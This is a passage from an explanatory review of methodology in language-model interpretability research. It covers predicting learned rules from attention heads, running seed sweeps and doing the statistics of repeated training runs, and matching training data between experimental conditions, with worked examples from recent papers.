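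The effects of ablation on the two kinds of string correlated at only 0.24. This is a problem for interpretability researchers, who often ablate a part, see no change on familiar inputs and conclude that the part doesn't matter. Li and colleagues suspect that models have backup circuits that can take over on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. They consider a null result on training-like inputs only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. They also acknowledge that flattening all attention at once can't show which head was responsible, since a hierarchical head may often occur alongside a more important one.

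### The same approach with English questions

The second group consists of 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. These are larger, with six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ essentially only in their seeds. From "My cat does chase the birds that do sing", the model should produce "Does my cat chase the birds that do sing?" Either of two rules gives this answer: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. In "My cat who doesn't sleep does purr", the first auxiliary is *doesn't* and the main one is *does*, so the rules disagree. All 79 models were perfect on the ambiguous sentences. (The content of the training text can also shift which rule such models learn.)

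Here the predictor was the presence of a head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of training-like sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of these 59 preferred the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The difference is real but modest, since predicting the main-clause rule for all 79 models would have been right about 67% of the time.

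The heads may also be doing something simpler than their name suggests. The main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in the sentences used to find them, so a head that only looks for the first auxiliary would also qualify. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an imagined translation model. If every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender, and no training example can show which. The bracket heads are less prone to this problem because many training-like strings contain both violations and other brackets.

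Removing the auxiliary heads changed the preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In this case, the heads neither caused nor hindered the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues therefore describe the harmful sign-matching heads as proof that heads can hinder the behaviour they predict, not as a general result.

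### Is a forecast enough?

Li and colleagues defend prediction as a goal separate from causal explanation. They call their view instrumentalist, after the position in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it mentions are real. On this view, a head can help predict which rule a model follows without helping to implement that rule. They compare their work to twin studies in genetics, which are correlational but can be more informative than editing a single gene, because an edit may disrupt unrelated processes. The comparison suits the question-formation models best. Twin studies work because they hold so much constant, and those 79 models differ only in their seeds, whereas the 270 bracket models also differ in depth and weight decay, which affect both the heads and the rule.

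Joshi and colleagues explain why such a shared cause matters. A head may correlate with a behaviour because it causes the behaviour or because something else causes both. In the second case, the correlation can disappear when conditions change. They cite probes that stopped working on new kinds of data, and argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Li and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they claim only a correlation and report the ablations that count against a stronger claim.

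The best evidence that causal role matters comes from a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when this model would answer correctly. One of their five tasks was to judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt predicted very well which answers would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.955. The AUROC fell to 0.627 when the researchers changed how prices were written, for instance by using another currency sign.

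Huang and colleagues' own method starts from an internal variable already known to affect the answer. It copies the variable's value from the new prompt into several prompts that the model has answered correctly, and checks whether the answers change as they should. This scored 0.907 on familiar prompts and 0.856 after the change in currency. Across ten such changes in five tasks, it was the best predictor in eight. Knowing where the information was located wasn't enough by itself, since an ordinary probe trained on the same causal variable dropped to 0.693. They also found early-layer features that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

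These results don't refute the bracket study, because Huang and colleagues predict whether one model will be right on a particular prompt, whereas Li and colleagues predict which rule a newly trained model has adopted. A feature that the model ignores is unlikely to explain an individual answer, but it can still indicate how training went if the new model was trained in a similar way. That similarity matters, since holding out a single combination of depth and weight decay lowered the heads' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 in Li and colleagues' study.

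Biderman, Saphra and colleagues treat prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well and explain nothing. They cite the bracket study as one that confirmed a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. That overstates the result if "mechanism" means something that produces the behaviour, given what happened when Li and colleagues removed the heads.

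Because of this distinction, someone choosing among finished models could reasonably treat hierarchical heads as evidence for or against a model, but strengthening a model's sign-matching heads to make it handle nesting better might well make it worse. Even for forecasting, the predictors needed many similar models whose behaviour on the diagnostic strings was already known. For brackets, testing a model on the 1,000 strings is quicker than examining its heads. The method would be most useful where nobody knows which inputs to try, but Li and colleagues say that repeating the analysis in a realistic setting would take further work.

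## Repeating the training with different seeds

Some of the 270 bracket models learned different rules even though they had identical settings and trained on the same strings, with only their random numbers differing. A researcher who trains only one model therefore can't tell whether its result is typical. Researchers can check this with a seed sweep, which means training the same setup many times and changing only the seed.

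### What the seed changes

Microgpt's single seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. In other programs, a seed may also control dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training (Bethard, *We need to talk about random seeds*, 2022). A seed can also control less than the researcher expects. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used three seeds to train a model that reads images and text, but did not pass the seed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. Printing the first few examples from two runs is enough to catch this mistake.

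Using separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order is safer. If both come from a single random number generator and the weights are initialised first, the data order depends on how many random numbers the initialisation used. Adding a layer could therefore change the data order, and a comparison of one-layer and two-layer models would no longer isolate the effect of depth.

Having two seeds also lets a researcher vary one source of randomness at a time. For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), researchers ran every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of order seeds, and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread of scores, as in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

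Varying either the initial weights or the data order can produce nearly the whole spread between runs, because training amplifies small differences. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, they would have combined to 0.0105, the square root of the sum of their squares. These are rough estimates from five models each, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a similar pattern over 4,000 runs of an image classifier. New initial weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 0.160 when everything varied. A researcher who varied only the weights therefore couldn't conclude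 that data order was unimportant.

Sometimes one source of randomness decides the outcome. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied attention-only transformers that could solve a task with any of several circuits. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, and sharp borders separated the starting weights that led to different circuits. They could map these borders because they had reduced the model to a few interpretable coordinates. They proved that weights that start within this reduced description stay within it throughout training, but they have only experimental evidence that ordinary random weights move towards it.

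A grid of weight seeds and order seeds, like the five-by-three grid in the bracket study, can show whether the initial weights decide the outcome in another setup. If they do, the 15 runs in a grid of that size amount to only five independent draws. To estimate how often a model learns a rule, it is better to give every run new initial weights and a new data order.

### Why an average is not enough

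Suppose a sweep of the 14-bracket task gave an average score of 57% on the diagnostic set. Every model might have learned to require equal counts and an opening bracket at the start, a rule that rejects 1,716 of the 3,003 strings. Or 57% of the models might have learned nesting and the rest counting. A plot with one dot per model would show which explanation was right.

Three runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek with three seeds. Two runs scored about 76% and the third 68.7%, so the mean of about 74% matches none of them. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7. Even this crude estimate overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

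In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used much larger sweeps to study emergence, in which some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Some researchers believe a model needs that size to learn the ability, while sceptics think the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. Zhao and colleagues suspected that chance contributed, because researchers usually train only one model at each size.

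The researchers used two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out the sequence from one to the other. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. For the addition task, it was trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. It wrote its answers backwards and had markers to help it line up the digits. The researchers trained 250 models of each size for counting and 200 of each size for addition, about 6,000 runs in total.

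Every model was trained until it converged on the lengths in its training data. At many sizes, the models still split into two groups on the longer test problems, one with high accuracy and one with low.

This split explains why a graph of accuracy against model size can look smooth or abrupt by chance. On the counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly as size increased for models trained with seed 93, but rose steadily for those trained with seed 205. Zhao and colleagues chose these two seeds as the most extreme cases. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the models comparable, because the initial weights of a small model and a large one aren't meaningfully related. Each point on the graph is therefore a separate random draw, and the graph jumps whenever one draw comes from the low group and the next from the high group.

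The underlying changes were mostly gradual. The proportion of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both grew steadily with size, even where the most common score jumped. There was also a real threshold, since no one-layer model could count to the longer length, however wide it was. Highly successful addition models first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the size that the task requires.

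On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The average fell only because fewer runs succeeded, while accuracy among the successful runs kept improving.

### Whether the scoring creates the split

The sceptics' explanation is worth testing because Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every token matched, which can make a modest improvement in the model look like a breakthrough. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets an entire 40-digit answer right 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, it gets the entire answer right 67% of the time.

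The researchers repeated the analysis with a measure that changes smoothly. They took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. The addition models still formed two groups, but the low group of counting models spread into a broad hump. Addition therefore provides the stronger evidence.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger model with about half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced its last attention layer and output matrix with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

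| Share of MMLU data | MMLU accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the multiple-choice task. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. Loss on the training mixture had only one peak, so the split was specific to the multiple-choice task.

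A score near zero is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model didn't produce a valid choice. Much of the split therefore comes from whether a model learned the answer format, though models that scored well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The 80 models got most of their weights from the same pretrained model, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much 80 separately pretrained models would vary.

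### How many runs are enough

When each run either succeeds or fails, the number of successes is distributed like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. If 30% of runs succeed, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, and a researcher who saw this would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn the rule.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ten successes in ten runs show only that the true success rate is above 74%, at 95% confidence (one-sided), because a rate of 74% would produce that result about 5% of the time. Similarly, no successes in 50 runs show that the rate is below 5.8%.

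| Runs | Chance that all fail if 30% succeed | If all succeed, the rate is above | If none succeed, the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 74% | 26% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 94% | 5.8% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The success rate is also uncertain when only some runs succeed. If half of 20 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 27% to 73%. With 200 runs and the same success rate, the interval narrows to 43% to 57%.

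Comparing two setups takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose a model learns nesting in nine of ten runs with weight decay and four of ten without it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly dividing these 20 runs, 13 of them successful, into two groups of ten would produce a split at least as unlikely as this one. The two-sided p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 runs in each group and the same proportions (18 and 8 successes), it falls to 0.002. If the model trains in a second, the 20 extra runs take about 20 seconds.

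A different limit applies when a researcher compares one fixed model with a set of reruns. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity by more than two runs of the same fine-tuning differ. Their null hypothesis was that the original model was just like another rerun. With *k* reruns, it would then be the odd one out with a probability of up to 1/(*k* + 1), so without further assumptions the p-value can't go below that, however large the effect. With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Counting the six pairs among four reruns doesn't lower the limit, because the pairs share runs. Chen and colleagues later completed 20 runs, and the original model lay outside the range of all of them.

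### What repeats and what does not

Models with similar success rates may still differ in when they learned the behaviour, what role a part plays, or which part plays it. A claim that a result "replicated" should therefore specify whether it refers to the behaviour, its timing, the role or the part.

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets* (ICML 2026), Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five seeds, and tested it throughout training. By their standard, the abilities measured by most of the word-association tests appeared at a reproducible time. But on three of the eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy rose to a peak and then collapsed.

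| Test | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

The collapse happened in all five seeds. By the arithmetic above, this shows only that it happens in more than 55% of runs, though there is little reason to doubt that it is common in this setup.

To find the cause of the end-of-sentence collapse, Li and Sreedhar trained two further models, with seeds 17 and 99, and compared each model's checkpoint from the peak with its final checkpoint. Activation patching pointed to the first three blocks in both models, with effects of 38.3 and 23.3 percentage points. The smaller effect was statistically weak (z = 1.83, below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96). Ablation then identified one critical head in the first block of each model, head 0 in one and head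 1 in the other.

The change in head number means very little. Swapping heads 0 and 1 along with all their weights would not change what the model computes, so there is no reason for a function to end up in the same numbered head in two runs. Checking whether every run has a head with the same role, and in which layer, is more informative. This requires a definition of the role that a program can apply to every model, such as the 80% criterion for hierarchical heads in the bracket study.

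Xu's six models are consistent with this, as they use different heads to recall the code word. So are the Pythia models, in which Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at similar times across seeds but in different places in the network.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely attention heads correspond between runs. The study trained small GPTs with two, four and eight layers, repeating each design 50 times. Each head in one model was matched to the head in the same layer of another model that had the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the correspondence, because the method always takes the best match available. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies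 weight decay separately from the gradient, made the heads of the deeper models more alike between runs, with little effect on the models' performance.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible because the outputs of different heads could add up to the same total. But they used one similarity measure for attention patterns and another for the residual stream, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

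In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every random draw fixed. Rounding differences alone typically changed the final weights by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the quality scores barely changed.

### Choosing, dropping and miscounting runs

Picking the best of several seeds is reasonable for someone who just wants a good model, but in a comparison of methods it favours whoever tried more seeds. If 30% of runs learn nesting, the best of ten will have learned it 97% of the time. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 10,000 seeds on an image classification task and found that the best and worst differed by nearly two percentage points, enough for many in the field to call an improvement significant. A researcher who repeatedly makes small changes to the code and keeps whichever version scores best may be unintentionally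 selecting lucky random numbers.

Bethard reviewed 85 language-processing papers that mentioned random seeds and judged that 48 used them in a risky way. Half of those fixed a single seed. The other half compared methods by varying only the seed, which Bethard criticises because a method can also be run with other learning rates, sizes and so on. Bethard considers it safe to vary only the seed when studying how one specified setup varies, but the objection does apply to broader claims, such as a claim about weight decay in general that rests on bracket models of one depth.

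Dropping failed runs can bias a result as much as choosing a lucky run. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models to study how easily a person can read their weights, and three did not train properly. It separated these three using a quality criterion fixed before computing any measure of readability, and it published the figures for all eight. This mattered because a collapsed model can appear easier to read than a good one.

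In an ambiguous task, researchers should distinguish models that failed to train from models that learned a different rule. A parentheses model that can't classify the ordinary validation strings has failed to train, and researchers may exclude it if they fixed the criterion in advance and report how many models they excluded. A model that classifies those strings perfectly but accepts the diagnostic ones has learned to count, which is one of the outcomes under study. If six of ten models learn nesting and researchers discard the other four as failures, the reported share of models that learn nesting rises from 60% to 100%.

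Another mistake is to treat every test answer as independent evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each independent run to one number before doing any statistics. Suppose four of five models learn nesting with weight decay, two of five learn it without, and the others learn to count instead. If the nesting models get all 3,003 diagnostic strings right and the counting models get them all wrong, the totals are 12,012 and 6,006 correct answers out of 15,015. A test that treated those answers as independent would give a p-value very close to zero, while Fisher's test on the ten models gives p = 0.52.

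The diagnostic set is complete, so each model's score on it is exact, and all the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. Saved copies from one training run don't count as additional models, because they share their initial weights and most of their training history.

### Training seeds and analysis seeds

Interpretability methods often use random numbers of their own. A researcher may randomly choose pairs of strings for patching, start a probe from random weights, or draw a random set of heads as an ablation control. Changing the analysis seed that controls these choices shows how reliable the method is on one model, but not what another training run would have produced.

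The terms are easy to confuse because some analysis tools are themselves trained. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns to break a model's activations down into a larger set of features, each active only occasionally. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) refitted such autoencoders with new seeds. With 512 features, 92% had a match in the refitted version, but with 32,768 features only 55% did. The paper calls these "training seeds", although they were used to train the autoencoder rather than the model it analyses.

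*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searches for a circuit in language models that read protein sequences. It runs the search five times, each with a different seed, and keeps only the parts that appear in at least four of the five results. In one model, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any result met this threshold. The threshold is a sensible filter for errors in the search, but all five searches examined the same trained model.

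The choice of examples can also change the result. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keep the parts that appear in nearly all the results. They prove, at a chosen confidence level, that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not change which parts are kept. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this kind of instability to the redundancy seen in the tiny XOR networks, where several circuits are interchangeable and a search may return a different one each time.

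A researcher who finds different circuits in two models therefore needs to know how much the results differ when they repeat the search on one model. Dufour and colleagues made a similar comparison for their image generators by training 25 networks and scoring each one on ten separate samples of images. The standard deviation was 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between samples from the same network, so most of the variation came from training. Drawing more samples would have reduced only the variation from sampling. For the parentheses models, the equivalent would be to train 25 of them and search each for its circuit with ten analysis seeds.

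Chen and colleagues represented each model's internal activity as a graph of which features were active together. Rebuilding the same model's graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it by about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. They had reported that the effect of one fine-tuning method grew with the number of training steps, but they withdrew the claim because the trend was within this error.

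## Matching the training data between conditions

A seed sweep measures how often one setup produces a rule, but it cannot show which property of the training data is responsible. Testing a property requires a second sweep on data that differ only in that property. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues that, with generated data, if only the distribution of examples changes and the task, tokenizer, model, optimiser and training procedure stay the same, any systematic difference in the results must come from that distribution.

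Changing only one property is harder than it sounds. Suppose a researcher suspects that a parentheses model learns nesting because some of its training strings are deeply nested. The depth of a string here means the highest value its running count reaches, so `()()` has depth 1 and `(())` has depth 2. Of the 429 correctly nested strings of 14 brackets, 196 have a depth of 4 or more. The simplest test is to delete those 196 and train again, but the deletion changes much more than depth. (These figures ignore the strings held out for validation.)

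| | All strings | Without the 196 deep ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training strings | 13,381 | 13,185 |
| Share with the answer yes | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Copies of each nested string in 100,000 balanced draws | 117 | 215 |
| Average number of `()` pairs in a nested string | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Length | 14 | 14 |

If the model then learned to count, the loss of depth might not be the reason. If the labels are left unbalanced, the model sees fewer positives, while rebalancing them nearly doubles how often it sees each remaining positive, which makes memorising easier. *Break Step* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models memorise duplicated sequences word for word, and that repeating a small part of the data can do more harm than its share of the tokens would suggest, although making a few passes over a whole corpus does little harm.

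If two conditions use datasets of different sizes, they also can't match in both the number of passes over the data and the number of optimiser steps. With the same number of passes, the model trained on the smaller dataset takes fewer steps and reads fewer tokens, but with the same number of steps, it sees each example more often.

Deleting examples from English text also changes sentence lengths and word frequencies. For instance, removing every sentence with a relative clause also removes many long sentences and many uses of *who* and *that*. It is usually better to replace each deleted example with one that lacks the property being studied but is otherwise similar.

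### Which sentences teach a grammatical rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) did this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* for the question task described earlier, in which a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. They suspected that centre-embedded sentences teach the main-verb rule, which they call hierarchical. These sentences have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

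Centre-embedded sentences can't appear among the training questions, because the two rules disagree on them and the answers would show which rule is right. But the training data also include a second task, in which the model repeats a sentence, and that sentence can be centre-embedded without showing which verb to move. Qin and colleagues therefore kept all the questions and changed only the sentences to be repeated. They trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, with the same 50 seeds for every dataset.

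All the models answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. Most seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences were all centre-embedded. When the copied sentences were all right-branching, none of the 50 seeds learned it, which puts the true rate below about 6%. None learned it without the copying task either. The right-branching set is the more informative control because it keeps the copying task. A comparison with questions alone could not have ruled out that copying any sentence helps.

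For a finer comparison, they built five datasets, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied sentences, and varied the proportion of centre-embedded to right-branching sentences. They generated the copied sentences by filling the grammatical structure of each original sentence with new words. Replacing as little as 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones made the models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. At 99% right-branching, the models consistently scored 0% on the diagnostic questions, which means they moved the first auxiliary.

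Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences unexpectedly raised accuracy to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing, so these models had learned neither rule. Right-branching sentences in this grammar have very few different structures, so this step also removed structural variety.

Qin and colleagues tested variety separately by keeping all 50,000 copied sentences centre-embedded and changing only the number of distinct structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised, applying the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and guessing on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, but with 50 or more the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that variety determines whether a model learns a general rule, and centre embedding determines which rule it learns.

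To measure instability, they saved each model every 2,000 steps, tested it on the diagnostic questions and calculated the total variation:

TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc(*t*) − Acc(*t*−1)|

Here Acc(*t*) is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and |*T*| is the number of checkpoints, about 150. A run that swung between 0% and 100% at every checkpoint would have a total variation of 1. A run that went from 0% to 100% without falling would have a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007, whether it rose gradually or in one jump. Total variation is therefore higher for runs that keep changing direction, and a late but permanent switch adds little to it.

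More runs oscillated when the data mixed the two sentence types. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures both outcomes occurred, depending on the seed.

A change in the data can thus alter the spread between seeds as well as the average, so both conditions need a sweep. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models with 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, each trained on 21 billion tokens of either web text or an equal mix of web and synthetic text. The synthetic text raised the average score by about five points and reduced the standard deviation between seeds by a factor of up to 2.5.

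Using the same seeds in every condition may also help. *Break Step* mentions a technique from simulation research called common random numbers, which gives two systems the same random draws so that their difference varies less. For Qin and colleagues' models, each seed would give a pair of models with the same initial weights but different data. The gain depends on how strongly the initial weights influence the outcome, which a researcher can check by seeing whether paired models tend to have similar outcomes.

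In Qin and colleagues' other task, the model changes a verb from past to present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become *smiles*, to agree with *zebra*, but a model that uses the nearest noun will write *smile*. Both sentence types can be ambiguous in this task, so it needs no copying. Qin and colleagues kept the number of sentences fixed and raised the centre-embedded share from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share approached 50%, most seeds succeeded on both types.

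The conditions are less closely matched here. "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" has one more word and one more verb than "The keys to the cabinets are here", so changing the proportions of the two sentence types also changes sentence length and the number of verbs. An embedded clause always needs a verb, but a researcher could put an equally long clause at the end of the right-branching sentences, as in the question task.

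### A missing construction

Researchers who study natural text can't generate replacements so easily. The best example to follow is probably Misra and Mahowald (2024), *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They asked whether a language model can learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing any in training. The construction is odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. It is also rare. They found 2,448 instances, or roughly one in every 5,000 utterances, in the BabyLM corpus of about 100 million words.

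The researchers removed all 2,448 utterances containing the construction, such as "a beautiful five days", and repeated other utterances until the corpus had its original number of tokens. They then trained transformers with 97 million parameters on the full and edited corpora, using three seeds for each. A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random choice would pass one item in 16, or 6.25%. The models trained on the full corpus passed about 70%, and those trained on the edited corpus passed 47%.

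Removing phrases changes how often some words occur, and a model may find a phrase less likely just because its words have become rarer. Misra and Mahowald dealt with this in the scoring. For a phrase *C*, they used

score = (1/|*C*|) × log [*p*(*C* | preceding text) / *p*₁(*C*)]

where |*C*| is the length of the phrase, *p* is the model's probability and *p*₁ is the probability from word frequencies alone, calculated on that model's own training corpus. Dividing by *p*₁ cancels the effect of word frequency, so the corpora did not have to match on it.

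The 47% has several possible explanations besides generalisation. One is that a model this size can learn any word order fairly well from little evidence. To test this, Misra and Mahowald scrambled the 2,448 phrases instead of deleting them, which changed only the order of the words. Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" passed 37% of the tests for that order, so they learned it less well than other models learned the real construction without seeing it.

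The search may also have missed some instances. In a final hand-checked sample, it found 17 of 18 instances. Misra and Mahowald therefore replaced 300 of the real phrases in the full corpus with scrambled ones. If 300 overlooked phrases were enough to teach a construction, the models should have become better at the scrambled order, but the results hardly changed.

This control is good but imperfect. With a sample of only 18, a search that missed a fifth of all instances would still find at least 17 about one time in ten, and it would have left about 600 instances in the corpus. Also, a model might learn more from 300 real phrases than from 300 scrambled ones, because other English text reinforces the real ones.

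Their next experiment tested this support by removing related constructions along with the original one, including about 63,000 phrases that treat a plural measurement as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way". Without these, the models gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect.

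Misra and Mahowald's largest edit affected about 572,000 phrases, nine times the number of measurement phrases. As a control, they removed the same amount of random text and left all the related constructions in place. Models trained on this corpus did almost as well as those that had lost only the original construction, so the loss of text cannot explain the 36.5%.

### A fairer random group

Random sentences may be shorter than the ones a researcher wants to test, or contain more common words. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) matched the two sets more closely. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they found the 60,000 sentences that seemed to help most without containing the phenomenon. They then paired each of these with a sentence of the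 same length, chosen at random from the ten candidates closest in average word frequency.

They then removed one group or the other and trained again from the same initial weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. Both conditions lost 60,000 sentences of nearly equal length, so no text had to be added to either to make them match. Removing the influential group lowered accuracy more than removing the other group in all 15 phenomena and for all five sets of initial weights, by a median of about 12 percentage points. In total, they trained 270 models on edited data, which took most of the study's 5,700 GPU-hours.

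For the five phenomena common enough to allow it, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the phenomenon. This did less harm than removing the influential group. However, between 13% and 87% of the direct examples remained in the corpus, so we can't conclude that direct examples hardly matter.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on data with and without a given property, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. The two models in each pair started from the same weights but read their data in independently shuffled orders. Changing the data order alone can cause almost as much variation as changing everything, so a small difference between the two models could be unrelated to the missing property. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the order the same and skipping the removed sentences, which requires nothing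 extra.

Sindlinger and colleagues also question whether success on a removed construction shows that a model has generalised in any interesting sense. The model might do somewhat better than chance because a few neighbouring words still tend to occur together. They cite a study by Oba and colleagues, who added evidence instead of removing it, inserting invented words into the training text so that they knew every sentence in which each word appeared. Their models learned from direct examples of a word's grammar but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

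Removing the same amount of text from each condition can also show that an effect is limited to one kind of test. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) used recordings of ten children's surroundings and removed either the child's own speech or, to control for the effect of having less text, the same amount of speech at random. Without the child's speech, the models needed 9.76 bits per word to predict new text, compared with 9.50 after random removal, and prediction was worse for all ten children. But on two grammar tests, the conditions differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

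### Sham edits

Editing a corpus often requires changes that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Researchers can make a control corpus by applying the same processing but leaving out the change of interest, just as a sham operation in medicine gives control patients the anaesthetic and the incision without the treatment.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) needed such a control in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*. To test whether unusual combinations of word orders are harder to learn, they altered the word order of English and Japanese, for example by putting English prepositions after their nouns. A program analysed each sentence and moved the right phrases. To reduce errors, they first removed the punctuation, and they also put the English text in lower case. If they had compared the altered text with ordinary English, the missing punctuation could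 have caused any difference.

They therefore trained models on three kinds of corpus: the original, the reordered versions, and a baseline with the same clean-up as the reordered versions but no reordering. Models trained on the baseline predicted text almost as well as those trained on the original, so the clean-up had done little harm. Comparing the baseline with the reordered versions could then isolate the effect of word order. Final prediction scores were similar, but the models usually took longer to learn the altered orders.

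The sham edit can't reproduce mistakes that occur only when words move. About 74% of the program's swaps of English verbs and objects were correct, and it found about 73% of the pairs it should have swapped. The altered corpora therefore contain errors that the baseline lacks, and irregular text is harder to learn in any language. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this noise could explain some or all of their result.

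Generating data from an artificial grammar avoids the errors. But *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) points out that the researcher then has to choose how often each word and construction appears, and these frequencies may not come close to those of a natural language. The data for every condition should still go through the same program. Qin and colleagues generated new copied sentences for all five of their mixtures, so they never compared new sentences in one mixture with original ones in another.

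### Matched exposure

Two corpora of the same size can still give a model different amounts of training. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compared models trained on ten million words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the BabyLM corpus, much of which is conversation. The BabyLM models did better on grammar, and the Britannica models usually did better at entity tracking, which requires following objects as they move between boxes.

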